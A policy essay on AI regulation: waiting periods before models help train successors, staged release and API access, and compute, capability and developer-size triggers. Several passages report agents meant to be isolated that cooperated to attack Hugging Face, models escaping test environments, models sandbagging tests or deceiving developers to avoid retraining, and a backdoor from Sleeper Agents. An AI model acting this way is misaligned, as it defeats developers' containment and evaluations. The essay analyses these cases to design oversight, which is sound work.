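In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A duty that begins when a company declares that its model has crossed such a threshold could therefore begin late, even if the company acts in good faith.

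Companies could also be required to disclose how much AI contributes to building their models. The share of code that AI writes is easy to report but is a poor measure of the pace of research. An agent could write 90% of a company's code while its researchers still spent most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. METR's assessment of Anthropic tried to measure the pace directly, but its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. A legal duty that began when AI doubled the pace of research would be very hard to apply when estimates vary this much.

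Disclosure to a reviewer also differs from disclosure to the public. METR could publish its general conclusions about Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. The concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a company automates its research would help others do the same, but the redactions prevent readers from checking METR's conclusions.

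METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* suggests that reviewers examine a developer's internal incidents as well as its pace of research. They would also assess whether training might be hiding evidence of worse behaviour, and whether agents inside the company could do serious harm without anyone catching them. In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate cooperated for days, which shows why the last question matters.

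### Waiting before a model helps build the next

Amodei's essay outlines a possible US law that would require developers to complete a risk assessment each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. They would also have to publicly disclose serious incidents involving the model. After training a model with "significantly greater capabilities", a developer would have to wait before using it to improve future frontier models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could make it much longer.

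Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait before a new model contributes to the next one. Amodei acknowledges that this is much shorter than the wait proposed for legislation, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which quotes a TechCrunch article. The argument for even this short a wait is that it gives researchers more time to study the model. Anthropic's staff can use the model for other work during the wait.

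The company has also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January and moved more than 100 technical employees to safety and security projects. It says it has since found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. But it did not pause smaller research projects, which Amodei expects to make up some of the lost time.

Researchers have tried to estimate how much these measures would slow AI progress. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports median delays from the group's model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

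| Measure | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |

A 60-day wait can cause a delay of more than 60 days because it applies again to each new model. But the total delay is less than the sum of the waits, because the company continues its research with the best model that has already finished its wait, which Gould and Bostock point out is only slightly behind the new one. The same reasoning explains why Lifland's group estimates that postponing a pretraining run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

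The two analyses share a model, so they are not independent, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. A wait that applied only to large improvements would probably have less effect.

Critics disagree about how much a short wait helps. Häggström, a mathematician, calls Anthropic's 14 days inadequate. If six more generations of Claude separated the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability, the waits would add only 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one. Lifland calls the 14-day wait a non-negligible step and a chance to practise the technique, but would prefer companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. The AI Futures Project has suggested that only models trained at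 least nine months earlier should assist with AI research.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) questions the strategy behind voluntary steps like this one. Amodei believes that responsible practices at a leading company spread, partly because competitors want to recruit the same people. Mowshowitz accepts that this can happen, but argues that Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence by doing so itself, and that its safety standards are still "woefully inadequate". If competitors copy Anthropic's experiment, 14 days could become the industry standard long before any legislature agrees on 60.

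The case for a wait also rests on the time it gives for testing, not just on slowing progress. A wait that delayed superintelligence by only a few weeks could still be long enough to discover that a model deceives its developer, but that depends on what the developer does during the wait. Anthropic's 14-day commitment, as Häggström quotes it, restricts what the company may do with a new model but does not specify any tests.

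The wording would also need to cover gradual improvement. Suppose a regulator could measure capability with a single score and counted a 10% increase as significant. If it compared each version with the one before, a developer that improved its model by 4% at a time would never have to wait. The rule in annawang's post avoids this by comparing each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait, so the third 4% improvement would trigger a new wait.

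It is also unclear when a wait should start. Anthropic counts from the end of training, but a company can keep training a model after its staff begin to use it. Filing a hash of the weights gives a definite date, but even a tiny change to them produces a different hash. If every new hash restarted the wait, a model that engineers adjusted daily would never become available. annawang therefore considers starting the wait from an earlier checkpoint that is similar enough to the final one, though somebody would have to judge what counts as similar enough.

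The designs would have had different effects on the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face if each had been in force when OpenAI developed the models.

| Design | What starts the duty | Would it have covered OpenAI's test? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's guide | Giving staff a substantially more capable or riskier model | Only if staff were also using the model for other work |
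| Amodei's risk assessments | Starting to train a frontier model, or to use it internally | Yes, with an assessment before training and disclosure of the attack |
| Amodei's 60 to 90 day wait | Training a significantly more capable model | Probably not, because the test was not research to improve future models |
| annawang's wait | Filing a checkpoint's hash | Probably not, because safety testing is exempt |
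| Patel's 90 days of public access | Using a model to build its successor | No |

A waiting period therefore cannot replace rules on testing. A law could require containment and incident reports from the first test in which a model uses tools, an assessment before staff use the model for other work, and a waiting period only before it helps build another model. The developer would then have to secure its tests during the waiting period, when it would probably be running more of them than at any other time.

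## Staged release, API access and open weights

Most existing safety duties begin when people outside the developer get access to a model, but developers rarely open a frontier model to everyone at once. Staged release means opening access in steps, to more people or in stronger versions, with a decision at each step. A law that imposes duties at "release" therefore has to specify which step it means.

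### Four properties of access

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) argued that open and closed are the ends of a range. She sorted AI systems from 2018 to 2022 into six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access through a website or app, API access, downloadable, and fully open, which includes the training data and code. Staged release fits awkwardly in this list because it is a timetable, with each stage giving people one of the other kinds of access.

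Four properties matter more to a regulator than where a system falls on the range from closed to open: who has access, what they can change, what the developer can see, and whether the developer can withdraw access.

| Form of access | Who gets in | What users can change | What the developer can see | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff and some contractors | Potentially everything, including the weights | Whatever it logs | Yes |
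| Hosted app | Anyone, or approved users | Little beyond their own requests | Requests and answers | Yes |
| API access | Customers, or approved users | Instructions and tools, and sometimes the model's behaviour through further training | Requests and answers, but not what customers do with them | Yes |
| Download for approved users | Applicants who accept a licence | The weights and any safeguards | Almost nothing | Only on paper |
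| Open weights | Anyone | The weights and any safeguards | Almost nothing | No |

These properties do not always change together. A hosted chatbot can have hundreds of millions of users and still be easy to switch off, while a developer that sends weights to ten laboratories cannot be sure of getting them back. A duty based only on the number of users would not cover the second case.

Contracts also affect what a developer can see. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company normally keeps customers' data for 30 days for safety monitoring, but some security customers can keep their no-storage agreements for now. Anthropic can therefore examine past requests from some API customers but not others.

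Later guidance from Partnership on AI based its recommendations on a model's capabilities as well as its form of release, and encourages developers to repeat their reviews after a major update, such as connecting a model to live databases. Developers have since given one model two forms of access, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, so a law that assigned each model a single release date would have to leave out one of them.

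### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text generator, in stages during 2019, from the smallest version to the largest. It published the weights of the 124-million-parameter version in February, the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the 1.5-billion version in November. The company explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the time between releases allowed it to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

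Four research partners studied the largest version of GPT-2 before the public could download it: Cornell University, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The three largest versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, and OpenAI took the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the largest. Middlebury showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda for four ideologies.

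OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest model's text, but concluded that it was not accurate enough to use alone. The company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Anyone who had downloaded the weights could run them privately, which limited what OpenAI could see.

The delay also depended on other developers' restraint. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Nobody had publicly released a copy as large as OpenAI's biggest, and some developers had adopted a similar staged approach. By November, larger language models had come out, but OpenAI kept to its plan so that others would have a complete example of a staged release.

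At each stage, OpenAI could withhold the next version, but it could not recall the last one. When a developer releases open weights in stages, a safety duty must therefore apply before each stage to be useful.

### LLaMA and the research licence

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights only to approved researchers, under a licence that prohibited commercial use. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and anyone could download them.

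Solaiman's paper, from the same month as Meta's announcement, warned that restricting downloads is unreliable because researchers share with colleagues and the developer cannot fully monitor them. Solaiman still considered such restrictions worthwhile because they make sharing harder. Early access to GPT-2 was easier for OpenAI to control because it involved only four partners, under a non-commercial agreement.

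A research licence is a private agreement, so it works best on people who signed it and have something to lose. A university that breaks the terms risks a lawsuit and may not get the next model. A large company will probably avoid building a product on weights it has no right to sell. The developer can also ask websites to remove unauthorised copies, as Meta did.

The licence does not let the developer see what happens on someone else's computer, and it creates no contract with a stranger who finds a leaked copy. The developer might claim copyright in the weights, but it is unsettled whether copyright protects them. If a fraudster uses the model to deceive people, the licence gives the victims no obvious claim, because it protects the developer's interests.

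A "research use only" licence also sets a purpose test, which raises the same difficulties that American judges met in patent law. A company can study a model and use what it learns in a product without selling the model. A regulator should treat a download under a research licence much like open weights, because the developer relies on every recipient to keep the weights safe.

### A research preview with a million users

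OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", to learn about its strengths and weaknesses from users' feedback. OpenAI (2022) described the launch as both a "research release" and the latest step in its "iterative deployment" of AI systems. The company evidently did not regard research and deployment as mutually exclusive.

Some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but a million people had used it within five days, according to a press account quoted by Willison (2023). OpenAI announced a $20 monthly subscription on 1 February 2023 (*Introducing ChatGPT Plus*, 2023). The company may have been sincere in calling ChatGPT research, since it collected feedback and offered prizes for it. But anyone could use ChatGPT for homework or office work, and the research label did not protect a student who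 copied a false answer into an essay.

Partnership on AI's category of "research release" is narrower than the phrase suggests. It covers only models released "in a restricted manner", and it excludes small individual projects. To help developers decide whether a model belongs there, the guidance asks three questions:

- Is the release meant to show research results, such as a demonstration or an adapted version of an existing model?
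- Would commercial use require significant further work?
- Is the model more limited or less reliable than commercial equivalents?

A developer can choose the category if the answer to any one of these questions is yes, so a company with a polished model could qualify by calling it a demonstration. The second question is the most useful for a law because the answer does not depend on what the developer intended. OpenAI would have had trouble answering yes to it for ChatGPT, since it was selling subscriptions two months later. ChatGPT fits better in the guidance's category for restricted API and hosted access.

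### Claude Mythos Preview and its partners

Anthropic opened Claude Mythos Preview to a much smaller group. Its staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, and the company announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. But *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced Anthropic's programme for using the model to secure important software, reports that many partners had already had the model for several weeks, so the staff-only period was considerably shorter than six weeks.

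The launch partners were Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, the chip designers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model only for defensive cybersecurity, such as finding flaws in their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for what it called a "research preview". After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

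Anthropic describes this arrangement inconsistently. In the system card, a safety report on the model, it wrote that it had decided "to release the model to a small number of partners". In a footnote a few pages later, it wrote that "the model has not been released". Both can be true if "release" in the footnote means general access, but a statute that left the word undefined would be open to the same confusion.

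On 2 June 2026, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. By October, security teams could apply for one of three levels of access to newer models, so in six months Anthropic had gone from picking partners itself to running a standing application process. Biologists later got a similar programme.

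Anthropic still decides who qualifies for early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed giving this choice to a neutral "staged release board". Outside auditors might then be less afraid of losing access if they published unflattering results. A board might also choose organisations that a developer would overlook, but it would cause delays when defenders need to repair software quickly.

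### Whether access can be withdrawn

Many people consider API access safer than open weights because the developer can reverse it. Events in June 2026 support this view. On 12 June, three days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received the US government's export-control order on them and began disabling both models for every customer. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July. A developer cannot disable weights that people have already downloaded.

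The order concerned only foreign nationals, but the withdrawal also cut off American customers because Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it restricted internal use as well as customer use.

A model becomes harder to withdraw as people come to depend on it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow way around its safeguards. Any developer with that many customers has strong reasons to hesitate before withdrawing a model, whether or not Anthropic was right in this case.

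An API also lets a developer repair a model's safeguards without withdrawing the model. Amazon researchers had found the weakness that led to the order by prompting Fable 5 to identify software flaws. Anthropic then trained a new filter, which it reports blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. This ability may be more valuable than the power to switch a model off, because developers will use it more readily.

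Revoking access to a model does not undo harm that has already happened. A small group from a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised by SiliconANGLE (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that one member was an Anthropic contractor. The group had been using the model for two weeks when the story appeared, though apparently not for cyberattacks. Anthropic later revoked the access, according to Cal-CSIC's Californian security bulletin *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026). If the group had attacked a hospital on the first day, revoking its access two weeks later would not have restored the hospital's computers.

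Customers can also get around withdrawal through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. A customer might send a million questions through an API, save the answers and use them to train its own model. If the developer then closes the account, the customer keeps the answers and the new model, which may lack the original's safeguards. A developer can limit the number of requests and look for suspicious patterns, but a customer can spread the questions across many accounts. The copy will probably be weaker than the original, so distillation reduces the advantage of API access without removing it.

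If thieves take the weights, the developer loses that advantage completely. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights. Solaiman reports that the weights leaked after 12 days. The company had planned to publish them, but the leak made them available before it chose to. A frontier developer's weights are just as vulnerable when only its staff use the model, so a duty to secure them should apply before any API launch.

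API access is still much safer than open weights for a model that could do serious harm. But being able to withdraw access is a poor reason to postpone safety tests until customers are using the model, since the first serious misuse might happen before anyone notices a problem.

### Fifty companies with an evaluation agreement

Suppose a developer gives 50 companies API access to an unreleased model for three months, under an agreement that calls this evaluation. Forty of them run test problems, send about 500 requests a day each, and report what they find. The other ten start the same way but soon use the model in their daily work, sending 30,000 requests a day each. One of the ten sells payroll software and ships its customers code that the model wrote.

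Under California's definition, access mainly for evaluation is not deployment. The developer could point out that 80% of the companies are evaluating the model, but the other ten send 300,000 of the 320,000 daily requests, so most of the use is ordinary work. Lawyers could also argue over whose purpose counts, since the developer may want test results while the payroll company wants code.

By June, many Project Glasswing partners were using Mythos Preview to write software patches and check new code before release. The main aim of this work is to secure the partners' software, not to evaluate the model, so California would probably have to treat the programme as deployment, even though Anthropic called the model unreleased.

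A clearer rule would be based on how the model's answers are used. If the payroll company tested the model on a copy of its code and discarded the results, that would still be evaluation, however realistic the test. Once it shipped code the model had written to customers, people who had never heard of the evaluation would depend on that code, so the duties of deployment should begin. The developer could see the sudden rise in requests in its logs but not where the answers went, so the agreement would have to require each company to report when it moved from testing to use.

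A developer should assess and secure a model before any outsider gets access, and reassess it before removing safeguards or letting customers train it further. It should run the most demanding tests before publishing open weights, and should also try to remove the model's refusals, because other people will try to do so after release. Partnership on AI recommends trying frontier models in limited, experimental environments before full deployment, which would give the developer better evidence for these decisions.

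If every small expansion of access required a new assessment, a developer might move straight from internal use to general access. A regulator could prevent this by letting one assessment cover a range of access, for example up to 200 vetted organisations that cannot retrain the model. The developer could then add partners as quickly as it liked within that range, and would need a new assessment only to go beyond it.

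## Triggers based on training compute, capability or the developer

Internal use and release both happen after a developer has trained a model. Lawmakers can instead base duties on the size of the training run, what the model can do, or which company built it. In principle, none of these triggers requires anyone to decide whether the work is research.

### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the number of basic arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, or ten trillion trillion. A developer can rebut that presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). California, New York and Illinois set their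 threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

A common estimate of training compute is C ≈ 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens it trains on. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. It then does about four more operations per parameter to work out how to adjust the weights, for a total of about six.

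Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25, which agrees with Meta's figure as listed in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). This is nearly four times the EU threshold but well below the American one.

The formula is harder to apply to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, counting 37 billion parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is DeepSeek's own figure and a third of the EU line. Counting all 671 billion gives 6 × 10^25, six times the line. The smaller estimate is correct because it includes only the operations the computers performed, but an outsider has to know how the model works to calculate it.

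The same paper gives outside estimates of 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. If these are right, GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model when it came out in 2025, fell below the state laws' threshold for training compute.

The main advantage of a training-compute trigger is that a developer knows roughly how large a training run will be before it starts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that such a trigger imposes little burden on the industry, because only a few companies can afford frontier training runs and each does one or two a year.

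### The 2023 order and SB 1047

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations, which no model on the market had crossed. Companies had to tell the federal government about training they were doing or planning, who held the weights, and how the model had performed in safety tests. This duty could begin before a model existed and applied whether or not the company meant to sell one. A lower threshold of 10^23 operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

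California's legislature passed a stricter measure, Senate Bill 1047, in 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing to train. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), developers would have had to write safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Some duties, such as being able to shut the model down, would have begun before training. Developers would also have had to assess a model before using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, even internally.

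Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting.

### Compute that the threshold misses

OpenAI's o1 model, also from 2024, soon supported part of Newsom's objection. It improved through reinforcement learning after pretraining and by working through a problem at length before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, though it was almost certainly below the bill's threshold. They report that developers once used about 1% of training compute after pretraining, but that by 2025 observers put the share at 10 to 20%.

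Lawmakers can deal with this by counting the later training too, as California's current law does. They can also set a separate limit for it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of proposed international agreements, describes one that would prohibit training above 10^24 operations in total or 10^23 after pretraining.

A rule based on training compute would still need to define what counts as training. If a developer spends 9 × 10^25 operations on training and another 2 × 10^25 generating training data with an older model, it crosses the American threshold of 10^26 only if the second figure counts. Failed runs that engineers restart from a checkpoint raise the same question.

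Compute spent when people use the model is harder to include. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that normally takes 10^26 training operations but might take only 10^24 if the model uses much more compute on each question. A regulator cannot add that compute to the training total in advance, because it depends on how long each user lets the model run.

A developer can also get a capable small model through distillation. New York's original law covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed that provision, according to the Center for Data Innovation.

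The opposite problem is that a fixed compute threshold covers more models every year as computing gets cheaper. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) gives a median forecast of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP because leading models now use about 100 times as much, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He expects the threshold to burden smaller developers.

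Whether a compute threshold should rise over time depends on its purpose. If it is meant to cover only the few most advanced models, it has to rise as those models use more compute, as the Center for Data Innovation recommends. But if 10^26 operations were enough to produce a dangerous model in 2025, they will still be enough in 2030, when many more companies can afford them. In that case, raising the threshold makes sense only if defences have improved or the original threshold was too cautious.

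Regulators mostly have to trust the compute figure that the developer reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that no existing regime has an independent technical way to verify reported compute, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that companies may not track the exact amount themselves.

### Duties that start with a dangerous ability

A capability trigger imposes a duty when tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as help make a biological weapon. This matches lawmakers' concerns more closely than a compute trigger does, and it can cover small models. The EU's AI Act partly allows this already, because the European Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as a systemic risk if its capabilities are comparable to those of models above that threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model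 with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could do this for ESM3, a protein-design model trained with about 10^24 operations.

In the United States, the AI Incident Reporting Act, a House bill from June 2026, would require developers to report a dangerous capability within seven days of discovering it. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), the Commerce Department would decide which models to cover and set the reporting thresholds.

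Setting those thresholds would be difficult. Companies have tried to set them in their own safety policies. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, some companies promise to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards are ready. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company it examined below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. The policies often rely on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

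Even with a numerical threshold, the result depends on how testers run the test. A model might break into 40 of 100 practice networks if it has ten minutes for each, and 60 if it has two hours. If the legal threshold is 50, the time limit determines whether the developer has any duties. A statute or regulator would therefore have to specify the time limit, the tools and how hard testers must try to get the model's best performance.

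Tests also come late. A developer can test checkpoints during training, but someone could steal a checkpoint with a dangerous ability before a test detects that ability. A test can also cause harm itself, as one did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. For example, a tester whose prompts all gave the year as 2023 would have missed the hidden fault in the *Sleeper Agents* models. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite early experiments suggesting that models might deceive their developers to avoid having their goals trained away, though researchers dispute how well these experiments predict ordinary behaviour. A model that deliberately did badly on a test could leave its developer below the legal threshold. Testers can counter this by training a copy to do the task as well as possible, but they can't be sure that the copy has shown everything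 the model can do.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's most serious objection is that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings burdensome duties. Legislators can weaken that incentive by making the tests compulsory, but they then need some other trigger to decide who must run them.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would use the developer as the trigger. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only illustrative. A covered company would have duties for all its risky activities, whether or not a particular model was large.

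They argue that frontier companies change much more slowly than their models. They also identify risks that don't come from any single large model. For example, a spy might steal the method for training one, or dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model. American law already regulates banks and insurers partly as institutions, because a mistake in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. A drug manufacturer, by contrast, usually can't make a drug more dangerous after shipping it.

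This approach also makes it less important to define what counts as a new model. A company could report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it had found in anything it was training, storing or using, and report separately before any decision likely to increase those capabilities substantially. This schedule would work even for an internal model that changed every day.

One objection is that a company could avoid the trigger by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already combine companies under common control in banking and labour law, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few frontier developers. Their reply is persuasive about subsidiaries but less so about how a company labels its spending, because their definition covers only activity that is "intended to develop or train" advanced models and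 has the express or foreseeable aim of making them broadly capable. An accountant would have to decide whether to count an engineer who improves both a chatbot and an advertising system. That brings back a small purpose test, though it would rarely matter for a company spending $5 billion.

The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend far less. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and offer no good way to regulate everyone behind the frontier. They argue that the largest developers would still need special rules, because the newest risks would appear with them first.

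Several laws and proposals combine the developer's size with training compute. In a June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test could cover a well-funded company that used its best model only internally and sold nothing. Such a company could avoid the heaviest duties under the state laws, which define a large developer partly by revenue.

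### Five hard cases

The cases below show how these triggers compare with triggers based on internal use and release. In the three cases about a company's unreleased model, the company used 2 × 10^26 operations to train the model and spends several billion dollars a year on AI research.

- A university trains a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, deliberately teaches it to put security holes in code, and studies it on an isolated machine.
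- Staff use an unreleased model to write training code for its successor.
- Testers connect an unreleased model to the internet to see whether it can break into practice networks.
- Fifty partner companies get API access to an unreleased model, and some use it for ordinary work.
- A company gives the weights of a model like LLaMA to approved applicants under a research licence.

| Case | Compute above 10^26 | Dangerous ability found | Developer spends over $1 billion | Internal use | External release |
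|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed university model | No | Probably not | No | No, if the team only studies it | Only if the team shares it |
| Model building its successor | Yes | Only if tests find one | Yes | Yes | No |
| Test with internet access | Yes | Perhaps, but only once the test is under way | Yes | No, if testing does not count as use | No |
| Access for 50 partners | Yes | Only if tests find one | Yes | Only if staff use it too | Yes, unless the law treats it all as evaluation |
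| Weights under a research licence | No | Probably not | Yes, if the company is large | Only if staff use it too | Yes, unless the law excludes access for research |

The university's training run takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations, less than 1/80,000 of even the EU threshold. It is reasonable for an isolated experiment to fall outside the rule. The model's fault is a tendency rather than a dangerous ability, since many programs can write insecure code.

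Triggers based on internal use or release would miss only one of the three company cases, the test with internet access. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the proposed SAFE AI Act, cited models that "break out of test environments" when she published its outline (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says the bill would have government evaluators test models before internal or external deployment. That would help with the model building its successor, but the evaluators' own tests would also need containment. A compute or spending trigger would already apply during testing, and would cover the test with internet access if its duties included containing tests.

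A compute trigger works worst for the research licence. LLaMA's largest version had 65 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 5.5 × 10^23 operations. A trigger based on the developer would cover it because Meta is very large, but would miss a small company that released the same weights. The Illinois law might not treat the licence as deployment if applicants mainly wanted to research the model.

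### Which triggers to combine

| Trigger | When it applies | Who can observe it | How a developer could avoid it | Cost to academics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before or during training | The developer, and its cloud provider if it rents computers | Distil a larger model, or leave some compute out of the total | Almost none at 10^26 |
| Capability | When a test finds the ability | Whoever runs the test | Test badly or not at all | High if everyone must test, low if they only report what they find |
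| Developer | When spending passes the line, or the company plans to pass it | Auditors with access to the accounts | Split the company or relabel spending | None directly |
| Internal use | When staff start ordinary work with the model | Staff, and anyone who can read the logs | Call the work evaluation | High unless small models are exempt |
| External release | When an outsider gets access | Recipients, and often the public | Keep the model internal, or call customers evaluators | High for teams that publish weights, unless small models are exempt |

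Compute and spending are good ways to decide which companies have duties, but they don't determine when each duty is due. A company that passed the $1 billion threshold in March would still need to know whether to assess its newest model before testing it, before staff used it or before customers did. The start of internal use and the release of the model supply those dates. Regulators would need access to company records to see when internal use began. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log their computing by type of work, including research, internal use and service to customers. An auditor could then see staff use of a new model increasing.

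The combination that covers the most cases applies to any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year or trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. Such a developer would have to contain its models from their first test with tools, assess them before internal use, and assess them again before outsiders get access. This would cover every case except the university's, without directly burdening academics.

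Anthropic's framework and the strictest parts of the state laws apply only to developers that have both a large training run and a large company. They would not cover a company that spent $3 billion on hundreds of small models working together, or a startup that spent $300 million on one enormous training run. A rule that applied to developers meeting either test would cover both of these companies. Requiring both tests spares small companies, which is Sacks's concern. Legislators could also spare them by giving small developers above the compute line only the duties to secure weights, contain tests and report incidents. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, took a similar approach, with requirements that varied by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

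A limited trigger based on capability could cover some of the remaining cases. Anyone who found that a model could, for example, help design a biological weapon would have to secure it and tell the government, however small the model or the laboratory. Academics would not have to run tests they had not planned. But a small company could still distil a dangerous model, and if it never tested the model, it would have no duties until it gave somebody access.

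## Who should police the line

A duty that begins at a model's first test, at internal use or at release has little effect unless somebody can check when that stage began. Developers have an incentive to choose the label that brings the fewest duties. Suppose a company records six weeks of a new model's work as "evaluation", but during that time its engineers add code written by the model to the system that trains the next one. Somebody has to read the logs, decide that this was internal use, and make the company meet the duties that apply.

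Seven kinds of body could police the line. The table below compares them roughly, and its last column matters most for a law that treats research differently from deployment.

| Body | Expertise | Independence | Access | Power to stop work | Speed | Who decides what counts as research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Highest | Lowest | Everything | Complete | Hours | The developer |
| Review committee | Varies | Partial | Mostly what researchers submit | Before work starts, and sometimes later | Weeks | The committee or its institution |
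| Private auditor | High but scarce | Depends on who hires and pays it | What a contract or law grants | Usually none | Days if on site, otherwise months | Often the developer |
| State office | Limited | High | Summaries and incident reports | Little | Months | The developer, unless a court disagrees |
| EU AI Office | Moderate | High | Documents, models and code | Over models on the EU market | Months | The Commission, then the EU's Court of Justice |
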